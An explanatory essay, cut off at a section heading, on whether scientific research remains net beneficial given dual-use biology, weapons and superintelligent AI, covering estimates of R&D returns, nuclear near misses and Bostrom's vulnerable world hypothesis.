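# Is scientific research still net beneficial when it enables synthetic biology, new weapons and superintelligent AI?

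## What does it mean to ask whether research is still net beneficial?

Scientific research, the systematic search for new knowledge, is net beneficial if the good that comes of it outweighs the harm, with both measured on a common scale. It has given people vaccines, fertilizers, electricity and computers, and economists credit it with much of the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the past two centuries. It has also given them nerve gas and the hydrogen bomb. The word "still" suggests that research was net beneficial for a long time but that this may be changing, because scientists are getting closer to knowledge that a small group could use to kill on a scale no earlier weapon allowed, and to machines that people may be unable to control.

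The question is difficult largely because of dual-use research, whose results people can use both to help and to harm. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and warheads, and genetic engineering is used in medicine but could also be used in an attack. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, describes science as always having been dual-use and predicts that AI will make it more so. The economist Matt Clancy, who took charge of innovation policy grants at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2022, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he at first thought the benefits of science were obvious and was frustrated that anyone doubted them. He came to think that his field had taken them for granted.

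Asking whether research is net beneficial means weighing fairly dependable gains against improbable but enormous harms. The usual method is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive then counts as eight million expected deaths, even though by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

### Where the worry comes from

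The worry is about a century old. The biochemist Haldane, in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), based on a talk given in Cambridge the year before, recalled watching a new star flare up over India and wondering whether its inhabitants had carried out "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity. Haldane doubted that anyone could stop research, since capitalists and rival nations both profited from it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had a different and gloomier worry, arguing in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that science gives rulers more power to do what they already want, which is mostly bad. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. From 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* carried a Doomsday Clock on its cover, and in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay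 titled "Can We Survive Technology?" Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the worry beyond weapons laboratories in Wired (2000). Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were pursuing for profit, would make knowledge alone enough for mass destruction. Two years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary that the debate now uses.

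The central term is existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes such risks from disasters that humanity can recover from, including even the world wars. It counts the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know at the time that the test could not ignite the atmosphere.

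A second term, the time of perils, comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Joy quotes. Sagan imagined civilizations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits and survive, and others perish. The time of perils is the period when a species can destroy itself and is not yet safe from doing so. Clancy uses the phrase more narrowly, for a period that begins when new biological capabilities cause a jump in the yearly risk of engineered pandemics, and excludes dangers from AI or nuclear weapons.

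Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. It would be a product of research that might end humanity or, if it didn't, might do most of the research that followed. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world could end, but in the same paper he recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help people deal with the other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. Cures and weapons would both arrive sooner, and governments would have very little time to respond to either.

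### Four questions in one

People who disagree about whether science does more good than harm are often answering different questions.

One version of the question is historical: has research been good on balance so far? Answering it means weighing the lives saved and incomes raised against the wars and poisonings that science made worse. The answer was less obvious in 1924, when Bertrand Russell called it "still a doubtful question", than it may seem now. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the historical evidence, however favorable, covers how progress has changed the quality of life and has no bearing on whether progress will also bring humanity's end closer.

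Another question is whether continuing research is better than stopping all of it. Hardly anyone proposes a complete halt, but arguments often rely on the comparison because a world without research looks so bleak. Bostrom's definitions nearly settle the question, because under them a permanent halt to technological development would count as an existential catastrophe, with humanity's prospects permanently lost. Someone who thinks it would be a decent outcome for present-day life to continue for a very long time need not accept that.

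A funder or a legislator more often has to decide whether a little more research, or slightly faster research, would be good. This is the question of acceleration, or making discoveries arrive earlier. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who pays for better scientific institutions, for instance by training the managers of research agencies or having important findings replicated. In the version he gave to 80,000 Hours, such grants speed science up by 10 percent, so after about ten years the world is a year ahead. A cheap tool for engineering viruses that was due in year ten would then arrive in year nine. If a superintelligent AI that could defend people against the tool still arrives in year ten, because the grants don't affect its development, people will have gone a year without that defense.

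Finally, one can ask whether a particular line of research is good. A vaccine program and a weapons program may both count as science, but we cannot judge either by their average effect. Funders should ask this question when they can choose which research to support, but often they cannot. A law that lets more skilled scientists immigrate, or a reform of peer review, speeds up whatever the affected scientists happen to be working on.

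A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a society had 10 points of welfare per decade before it began doing research, and research then raised this to 20, 30 and 40 over three decades. An unstoppable asteroid will destroy the society seven decades from now. One line of research adds 10 points to every decade but will also lead to a weapon that kills everyone at the end of the fifth decade.

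| Choice made today | Welfare in each coming decade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all research | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 280 |
| Carry on as before | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, then extinction | 350 |
| Bring everything forward by a decade | 60, 70, 80, 90, then extinction | 300 |
| Carry on, but drop the fatal line | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 490 |

Research has been good so far, since the society has had 90 points in three decades instead of 30. Continuing research is also better than stopping, with a total of 350 points rather than 280, even though research will kill everyone. But speeding it up would lower the total by 50 points, because the society would skip a decade worth 50 and get no extra decade at the end to make up for it. The line of research that kills everyone lowers the total by 140 points, although it improves life in every decade until the last. Once the society has dropped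 that line, faster research becomes desirable again, because bringing the remaining research forward by a decade would raise the total from 490 to 560.

The loss from going faster illustrates Ord's argument, but it depends on what determines when the end comes. In the table, the weapon arrives at a certain stage of knowledge, so faster research brings it sooner. If there were no weapon and the asteroid were due at the end of the fifth decade, faster research would yield 400 points instead of 350. Ord does not claim to know which kind of ending humanity faces. The example also treats the fatal discovery as certain, whereas the dispute is largely about whether its probability is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

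### How much the future counts

The totals above give a point of welfare in the seventh decade the same weight as a point today. That is a moral choice, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. His reason was that only the second war prevents all future generations from existing. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) estimates how many lives that could be. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10 million billion lives. Counting those lives raises the expected loss from the one-in-a-thousand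 chance of extinction from eight million lives to ten trillion, and almost any ordinary benefit of research looks small in comparison.

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the lives of people who may never exist are worth as much as the lives of people alive now. Many people reject that. If never being born wrongs nobody, the harm of extinction is mainly the death of everyone now alive, which is terrible but can be outweighed by gains in health and income. So two people who assign the same probabilities can still disagree about whether science should go faster.

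A discount rate is the percentage by which a calculation reduces the weight of benefits and harms for each year they lie in the future. At a yearly rate *r*, a unit of welfare *t* years away counts as 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> of a unit today. Welfare a century from now keeps about 14 percent of its weight at a rate of 2 percent and about 82 percent at 0.2 percent. An endless future at today's level of welfare is worth roughly 50 years of the present at the higher rate and 500 at the lower one. In the invented society, faster research is net harmful at any rate below about 3 percent a year and net beneficial above it, because a high enough rate gives the lost decade at the end too little weight to outweigh the benefits.

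Economists have several reasons for discounting, and not all of them apply here. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them than for someone today. That is a reason to discount money, but not to care less whether those people live or die. Another reason is impatience, but Ord objects that an argument for progress built on it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Clancy sees few ethical grounds for counting future people less, and discounts because we don't know what the future will be like. He supposes that each year there is some chance *p* that the world stays similar enough to the past for old trends to be a guide. He then weights effects *t* years away by *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, the chance that those trends are still a guide by then.

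Ignorance of the future seems the best of these reasons to discount it, but it applies poorly to extinction. We can't predict what a new drug will do for people in a thousand years, but we do know that if humanity dies out this century, no one will be alive then. Clancy recognizes this problem and treats extinction separately. A constant rate also gives strange results over long spans. Someone living 10,000 years ago who discounted at half a percent a year would have given today's entire civilization less than a billion-billionth of the weight of their own. One can reply that nobody then could have foreseen or affected what happens today, but that reply is fair only because they had no means of ending the species.

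### The main answers

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that research has been good so far, and few want to end it. The disagreement is about whether to speed it up and about particular lines of research.

Some people want faster progress. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for the highest rate of economic growth that can last. He has guessed, half joking, that civilization has only 700 or 800 years left, and over so short a span the growth rate matters a great deal. His reason is not impatience, since he once wrote with Parfit against discounting future welfare. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, which promotes technological progress, suspects that greater knowledge and wealth may be the best protection against catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen goes furthest. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares how different groups imagine the future of AI, describes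 him as treating technology as a redemptive force and no experiment as too dangerous.

Clancy would pursue speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate projects, and except in rare cases he wouldn't worry much about how one affects the other. He thinks faster science is very unlikely to be bad on balance, but not so unlikely that anyone can ignore the possibility.

Bostrom and Ord care more about which technologies advance. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that, for example, vaccines and sensors arrive before the weapons they guard against. Ord is open to the same idea but warns advocates of progress that it may not suit them. If advancing everything at once were harmful but advancing some parts were good, then advancing only the other parts would be even worse than advancing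 everything, and those parts might include much of technology and economic growth.

Others would slow or stop whole fields. Joy called for "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California holds the bleakest view. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, it expects technological progress to end in existential catastrophe.

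## How good has research been so far, and what does the record prove?

Most of the evidence that research has been good so far comes from economists, who estimate how much income each dollar spent on it produces, and from epidemiologists, who estimate how many deaths it has prevented. Both groups' estimates are large, but they leave out much of the harm research has done and nearly all of the harm it has risked.

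### What a dollar of research returns

The social return to research is what everyone gains from it, including rivals who copy an invention, customers who would have paid more for it and later inventors who build on it. Tracing one idea's benefits to all these people is close to impossible, especially for something like calculus, which people have used since the seventeenth century. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) avoid this problem by treating the whole American economy as one big research project.

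Suppose the United States stopped all research and development (R&D) for one year and then took up exactly the same projects again. It would save a year's spending on R&D, which is about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later discovery would arrive a year late, so in each future year people would be poorer by one year's growth in income per person, or about 1.8 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 1.8 percent of income forever is as bad as losing 36 percent of a single year's income today. The return is the loss divided by the saving:

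(*g* / *r*) ÷ (*x* / *y*) = (0.018 / 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

Here *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the discount rate and *x* / *y* is the share of income that goes to R&D. A dollar of R&D has therefore returned roughly $13 in benefits on average. This estimate includes the costs of failed and duplicated projects, which older studies of individual successes, such as hybrid corn, left out.

The result depends on assuming that growth would stop without R&D and that R&D deserves all the credit for growth. Jones and Summers relax this in several ways. If new ideas are useless until firms build them into new machines, the cost of the machines belongs in the calculation, and the return falls to about $4. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, it falls to $4.90. If half of productivity growth comes from workers getting better at their jobs without any investment, the return halves. Other corrections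 raise it. Official statistics have tended to overstate inflation and so understate growth. Correcting for that could raise the return above $20, and so could counting the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers find it difficult to get below $4, but they make most of these corrections one at a time. Combining the cost of the machines with workers' free learning would bring the return to about $2, still twice the amount spent.

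The discount rate matters more than most of these corrections. The return is almost $67 at a rate of 1 percent and $9.50 at 7 percent. But anyone who uses the low rate to support research has to apply it to future catastrophes too. A year's pause would also have delayed dangerous discoveries, which the formula doesn't account for. Jones and Summers subtract nothing for weapons or for deaths from pollution, which affect national income only when they change how much people produce.

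Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern government-funded research. They are hard to make because governments may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, searched decades of American legislative history for budget changes unrelated to the business cycle, then looked at what happened to productivity. *The value of public R&D* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), instead combines existing British studies. It starts from an estimate that £100 million of public research raises private output by £40 million a year after six years, and adds the benefits of the private research that public money attracts. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) at the Congressional Budget Office, in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, model the effects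 of an extra $30 billion a year in federal R&D funding for ten years.

| Estimate | Research covered | Return | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers | All American R&D | About $13 per $1, with a range from $4 to over $20 | Unlimited |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | American public R&D, excluding defense | 140 to 210 percent a year, before depreciation | Effects within 15 years |
| DSIT | British public R&D, excluding defense | £8 per £1, after costs | 60 years |
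| Campbell and colleagues | American federal R&D, excluding defense | $3.57 to $3.82 of GDP per $1 | 30 years |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Campbell and colleagues call the evidence thin and rely heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose results come mostly from changes in NASA's budget. NASA accounts for only about 13 percent of the spending in question, although leaving it out gives similar but less precise results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* refers to "wildly different estimates" and says that researchers rarely establish rigorously what would have happened without the funding. Still, the disagreement is over whether the return is large or very large.

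Defense research is an exception. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether it raised or lowered productivity, though it has made up about a quarter of American R&D spending since 1947. The biology that Clancy worries about is mostly civilian research, where the returns are highest, so research with high returns is not necessarily safe.

The returns also depend on ideas spreading. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) estimates that R&D by American firms with patents is worth 6.24 times as much to society as to the firms. But without the knowledge that spills over to other firms, more than 90 percent of the R&D by firms with less than 5 percent of their market would be worth less than it costs society. When a small firm cuts its costs, it draws workers away from larger rivals, where their work was often worth more to customers than their wages reflected.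 So the argument for subsidizing small firms' R&D depends almost entirely on other people learning from what the firms discover, which is also how dangerous knowledge spreads.

### How much of longer life is due to science?

Jones and Summers note that American life expectancy rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018. In the United States, 100 of every 1,000 babies born in 1915 died in infancy, compared with fewer than six in 2017. According to *Changes in life expectancy 1950–2010*, the highest national life expectancy in the world has risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840.

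Researchers can estimate a single technology's share of the improvement by comparing the real world with a hypothetical one without it. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* does this for vaccines against 14 pathogens and estimates that they have prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, 146 million of them among children under five. It attributes 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality to vaccination. In *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, 16 research groups modeled 98 poorer countries and estimated that vaccination prevented 37 million deaths between 2000 and 2019, with a plausible range of 30 to 48 million.

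These numbers measure what vaccination achieved, and research was only part of that. Scientists had developed vaccines against measles and polio well before 1974, and much of the later progress came from people who kept the vaccines cold and delivered them to villages.

No comparable model exists for life expectancy as a whole, and the share due to science is harder to estimate. The physician Thomas McKeown argued that medicine deserved little credit, partly because deaths from tuberculosis in England had fallen steeply before doctors had an effective drug for it. *Health system outcomes and determinants amenable to public health in industrialized countries* describes a long dispute between McKeown's side and researchers such as Mackenbach and Bunker, who think medical care made a reasonable contribution. *Quality of life returns from basic research* quotes an American commission that attributed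 recent gains largely to lower blood pressure, less smoking and better diets. The commission also thought that lung cancer from smoking had roughly canceled out progress against other cancers.

Jones and Summers reply that research was behind many of these changes too. Cities cleaned up their water because of the germ theory of disease, and people gave up smoking because scientists had shown that it killed them. That seems right, but it means the share due to science depends heavily on what we count. If we credit research for the campaign against cigarettes, we should also partly blame it for the machines that made cigarettes cheap.

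### The harm that research has done and risked

DSIT's examples of successful research include the discovery of the ozone hole by British scientists in Antarctica. The discovery saved the UK an estimated £6.1 billion in crop damage and skin cancer. But industrial chemists had also invented the gases that caused the hole, and almost any technology will look good if we count the benefits of repairing its damage but not the damage itself.

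Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who led the development of those gases, had earlier discovered that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol remained on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

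Fossil fuels have killed far more people. Estimates of yearly deaths from the air pollution they cause range from about one million to almost nine million, not counting the effects of climate change. Vaccines have prevented about three million deaths a year since 1974. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because pollution mostly kills older people, while each death prevented by vaccines saved 66 years of healthy life on average. How much of the blame belongs to research is also debatable, since people burned coal long before there were research laboratories. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that economists of innovation may accept climate change as an exception to the rule that progress is good, but tend not to think of it as a technology problem. Yet coal, oil and gas largely powered the growth that Jones and Summers attribute to R&D.

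Chemical weapons have killed fewer people than their reputation suggests. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, a small fraction of the deaths from artillery. The German chemist Fritz Haber, who organized the first large chlorine attack in 1915, had also found how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertilizer made this way now helps feed about half the world's population. Even counting the deaths from gas and from the explosives that German factories made with this ammonia, Haber's research has probably saved many more lives than it took.

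Nuclear weapons are much harder to put on the ledger, because most of the harm is harm that didn't happen. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and a little over 200,000 people by the end of 1945. Since then there have been several near misses:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident concluded that a single simple switch had kept one of them from exploding.
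- During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready before other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed the situation.
- In November 1979 the screens at the American warning center showed a large Soviet attack, which turned out to be a training exercise.
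- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm.
- In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a rocket that looked like a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case used for ordering a nuclear strike. The rocket was Norwegian and carried instruments for studying the northern lights.

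Nobody knows how likely any of these incidents was to lead to nuclear war. They can be read as several narrow escapes or as evidence that there was usually another safeguard, since in 1983 Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm. Either way, a fair account of nuclear weapons has to include the risk people ran as well as the deaths, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still taken a risk. If a full nuclear war would have killed a billion people, a yearly chance of about 0.3 percent since 1974 would have meant about as many expected deaths as vaccines have prevented in that time. But if fear of nuclear weapons prevented another world war, they might have saved tens of millions of lives.

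### Whose welfare counts

If we count only humans who have lived so far, research has almost certainly been net beneficial, unless the risk of nuclear war was very high. The benefits include most of modern medicine, including vaccines, and food for several billion people.

Counting animals makes the answer less clear. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and research helped make this possible. Vitamin D supplements let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, and drugs limited disease in crowded sheds. Breeders then produced much heavier birds. A typical meat chicken of 1957 weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while a 2005 breed weighed 4.2 kilograms. Many modern birds have trouble walking.

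About three chickens are alive at any time for every human. If their lives are bad on the whole, and we blame research for all of them, their suffering would cancel out research's benefits to humans if each chicken's suffering mattered about a third as much as what research has added to an average human life. Many people would find a third absurdly high, though it seems less absurd to someone who thinks a chicken's pain is about as bad as a person's. Including farmed fish, which may be even more numerous, would lower the threshold.

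For someone who gives future people equal weight, the verdict on research so far depends largely on how close it has brought humanity to extinction. On Bostrom's estimate of how many people could still be born, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Research also protects future people, for instance by finding dangerous asteroids, but the yearly risk from asteroids was already tiny. The near misses may not have brought humanity very close to extinction, because even a nuclear war that killed billions would probably have left survivors who could rebuild.

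### From past success to future success

In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay asked why people with "nothing but improvement" behind them should expect nothing but deterioration ahead. Advocates of progress still argue this way, and they have more evidence than Macaulay did. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but new varieties of wheat and rice helped prevent famine on that scale. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over ten years, and won.

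The argument also includes a reason to expect the trend to continue. Research gives people more options, and they mostly pick the ones that make their lives better. When they make a mistake, as with lead or the ozone layer, further research helps them notice and correct it. Anyone who expects the trend to end should therefore have to explain why.

The record so far is a good reason to expect the next drug or engine to do more good than harm, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of research where a mistake could leave nobody alive to correct it.

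One problem with the record is that only survivors can study it. Suppose civilizations on a thousand planets invent nuclear weapons, and 900 of them destroy themselves within a century. Historians on the remaining hundred planets would see that their own civilization had always survived, just as they would if all thousand planets had been safe. They therefore can't tell from survival alone how dangerous their past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

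Some philosophers would count our survival as evidence about past risk. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our being here is some evidence that the world was fairly safe. The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such a war is real evidence about the risk.

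The absence of a nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the risk has been low. The United States and its main rival have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war between them had been 1 percent, they would have had a 46 percent chance of getting through the next 77 years without one. At 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 93 percent. The peaceful record is only twice as likely at the lower rate, which is too small a difference to settle which rate is closer to the truth. If a war would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is one million a year at the lower rate and ten million at the higher. Vaccines have prevented three million deaths a year, which is between the two, so we can't tell from the absence of a war whether nuclear weapons have killed more people in expectation than vaccines have saved.

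Economic averages can also miss rare disasters. An earthquake insurer may make a profit every year until the earthquake comes, so its past profits are a poor guide to whether it charges enough. The growth rate that Jones and Summers use comes from decades without a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Averages can miss rare benefits too, because a disease that researchers stop before it spreads leaves few deaths to count.

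Past benefits are also very weak evidence of how long they will last. Jones and Summers treat each gain as permanent. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance that everything ends would lower their basic return only from $13.30 to $11.10, mostly because a 5 percent discount rate already gives little weight to anything more than a few decades away. If a discovery both raised incomes and shortened humanity's future, as Ord fears some might, the gain would show up in the statistics long before the loss. An economist assessing nuclear physics in the autumn of 1938 could have listed radium treatments for cancer as a benefit and the poisoning of some factory workers as a harm. That December, chemists in Berlin found that they had split the uranium atom, a discovery that led to nuclear weapons.

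## Why might future discoveries do more harm than past ones?

The first atomic bombs cost the United States more than $20 billion in today's money, largely because the material that explodes in them is so hard to make. That difficulty has helped limit nuclear weapons to nine governments. But nobody planned it, and the chemists who split the uranium atom in 1938 could not have known about it. Most arguments that research may become more harmful start from the possibility that some future discovery will be as destructive as the bomb and much easier to use.

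### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than caution.

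Even a long run of harmless draws can leave a substantial chance of drawing a black ball later. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. After 10,000 major inventions without a black ball, they would put the chance that the next one is black at only about 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one black ball among the next 10,000 at about one in two. Someone who starts out thinking that there may well be no black balls would estimate lower chances.

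Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world's current one, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even crimes that nearly everyone abhors, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

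Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist who discovered this couldn't keep it secret for long, because others would discover it too, and persuading them not to publish would mean telling them why. A single attacker would destroy a city, not civilization, but among billions of people there would probably be hundreds willing to attack, out of hatred, greed, delusion or even curiosity. The world would be just as vulnerable if an attack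 took a small team a year of work but one success could kill billions. Bostrom calls both cases Type 1 vulnerabilities.

A "safe first strike" (Type 2a) could happen even if everyone involved had ordinary motives. During the Cold War both superpowers hid missiles on submarines, so whichever side attacked first could expect to be destroyed in return. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have escaped almost unharmed. Even leaders who wanted peace would then have had a reason to attack, for fear that the other side was about to.

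In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type 2b), millions of people cause the damage by doing ordinary things, such as driving. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, the world might be heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Each driver would add almost nothing to the warming and would have little reason to stop.

A discovery could also do harm by accident, even if everyone behaved responsibly. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario (Type 0), a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to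 the explosion. A similar mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere might have killed everyone.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rules out halting technology, though he favors avoiding especially dangerous lines of work. Changing people's motives could help when the danger comes from a few states, but not when one malicious person could cause a catastrophe. That leaves much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. Policing could deal with nuclear weapons that individuals could easily make, and a world authority able to disarm states could deal with weapons that let a state strike first without fear of retaliation. A virus that let one person kill billions would require both, because any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

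Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers could question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. He presents safety from black balls as one reason to develop such powers, but leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger.

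### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, asks whether science will eventually uncover "recipes for ruin", technologies that threaten civilization and that individuals could easily make with the right knowledge. Nielsen had spent most of his career trying to speed up science, but he wrote that he had begun to question whether this was a good idea.

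Nielsen's main reason is that deep understanding of nature tends to be dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. In *Which Future?* (2026), he makes the same point about medicine. Researchers who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapies have to learn how to control side effects and spread, and that knowledge could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. He admits that this is only a rule of thumb. He thinks that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm depends on how our particular universe works, and that no one can settle the question by logic.

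*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that easy routes to catastrophe could exist even though nature hasn't stumbled on one in the past few billion years, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged. People who understand the underlying science can go straight to the important arrangements, as they did with nuclear weapons.

Such a technology may be possible even if it sounds absurd. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was President Truman's chief military adviser, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with no oxygen in its air and magnesium dust as common as sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to fear one. But once their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, anyone could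 set the whole surface on fire. The example illustrates that a discovery's danger depends partly on the materials already in the environment. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but this point does not depend on the details.

Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. So nuclear weapons are expensive because of the particular way physics lets people release that energy, not because destroying a city has to be expensive.

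All this makes recipes for ruin believable, but it doesn't show that they are likely. The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was believable too, and it turned out to be wrong. Nielsen now thinks people should ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could have caused enormous suffering but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only superpowers could afford the means. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups, although experts disagree about how many people could carry out such an attack.

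### Is harming easier than helping?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave a more general reason to fear the growth of knowledge: people find it easier to harm than to help. In later work they used the example of a driver who could kill several pedestrians on any ordinary day but will rarely get the chance to save as many. Someone can save a thousand people only if they are already in danger, but killing a thousand doesn't depend on that. A body or a city also needs many parts to work at once, so there are more ways to wreck it than to improve it. If knowledge increases each person's power both to help and to harm, the power to harm will remain greater.

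Vaccines alone have saved more lives than nuclear and chemical weapons have taken. Destruction is easier, but helpful projects have largely made up for this by attracting cooperation that most destructive ones don't. Vaccines needed the cooperation of millions of people, from the scientists who developed them to the nurses who gave the injections. The argument that future discoveries might do more harm is therefore strongest where new knowledge lets someone do great harm without much help. AI could have this effect, according to AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), because it could do work for which a would-be mass murderer now needs willing colleagues. It could also speed up the work of people trying to prevent such attacks.

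Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. They were especially worried about cognitive enhancement, which would use similar methods to make people more intelligent, because it would speed up science without making anyone kinder. They argued that if safe moral enhancement is a long way off, there is reason to consider opposing cognitive enhancement.

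Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), points out that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear may make moral enhancement possible. The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay research that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), extend his objection, arguing that it would also delay moral enhancement itself. Harris also objected that people who have become unable to choose evil have lost an important freedom.

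In their 2011 reply to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu accepted that developing moral enhancement would take humanity further into danger before getting it out. They defended giving special weight to even a slight risk of a major catastrophe. But that principle can't settle whether to speed up or slow down research, because both choices carry such a risk. Moral enhancement would also have to reach nearly everybody. *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* (2018) notes that the drugs would need to have similar effects in most people's brains, and that many healthy volunteers would have to take part in possibly risky trials. The people most likely to attack others are presumably among the least likely to volunteer.

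### When more people can do it

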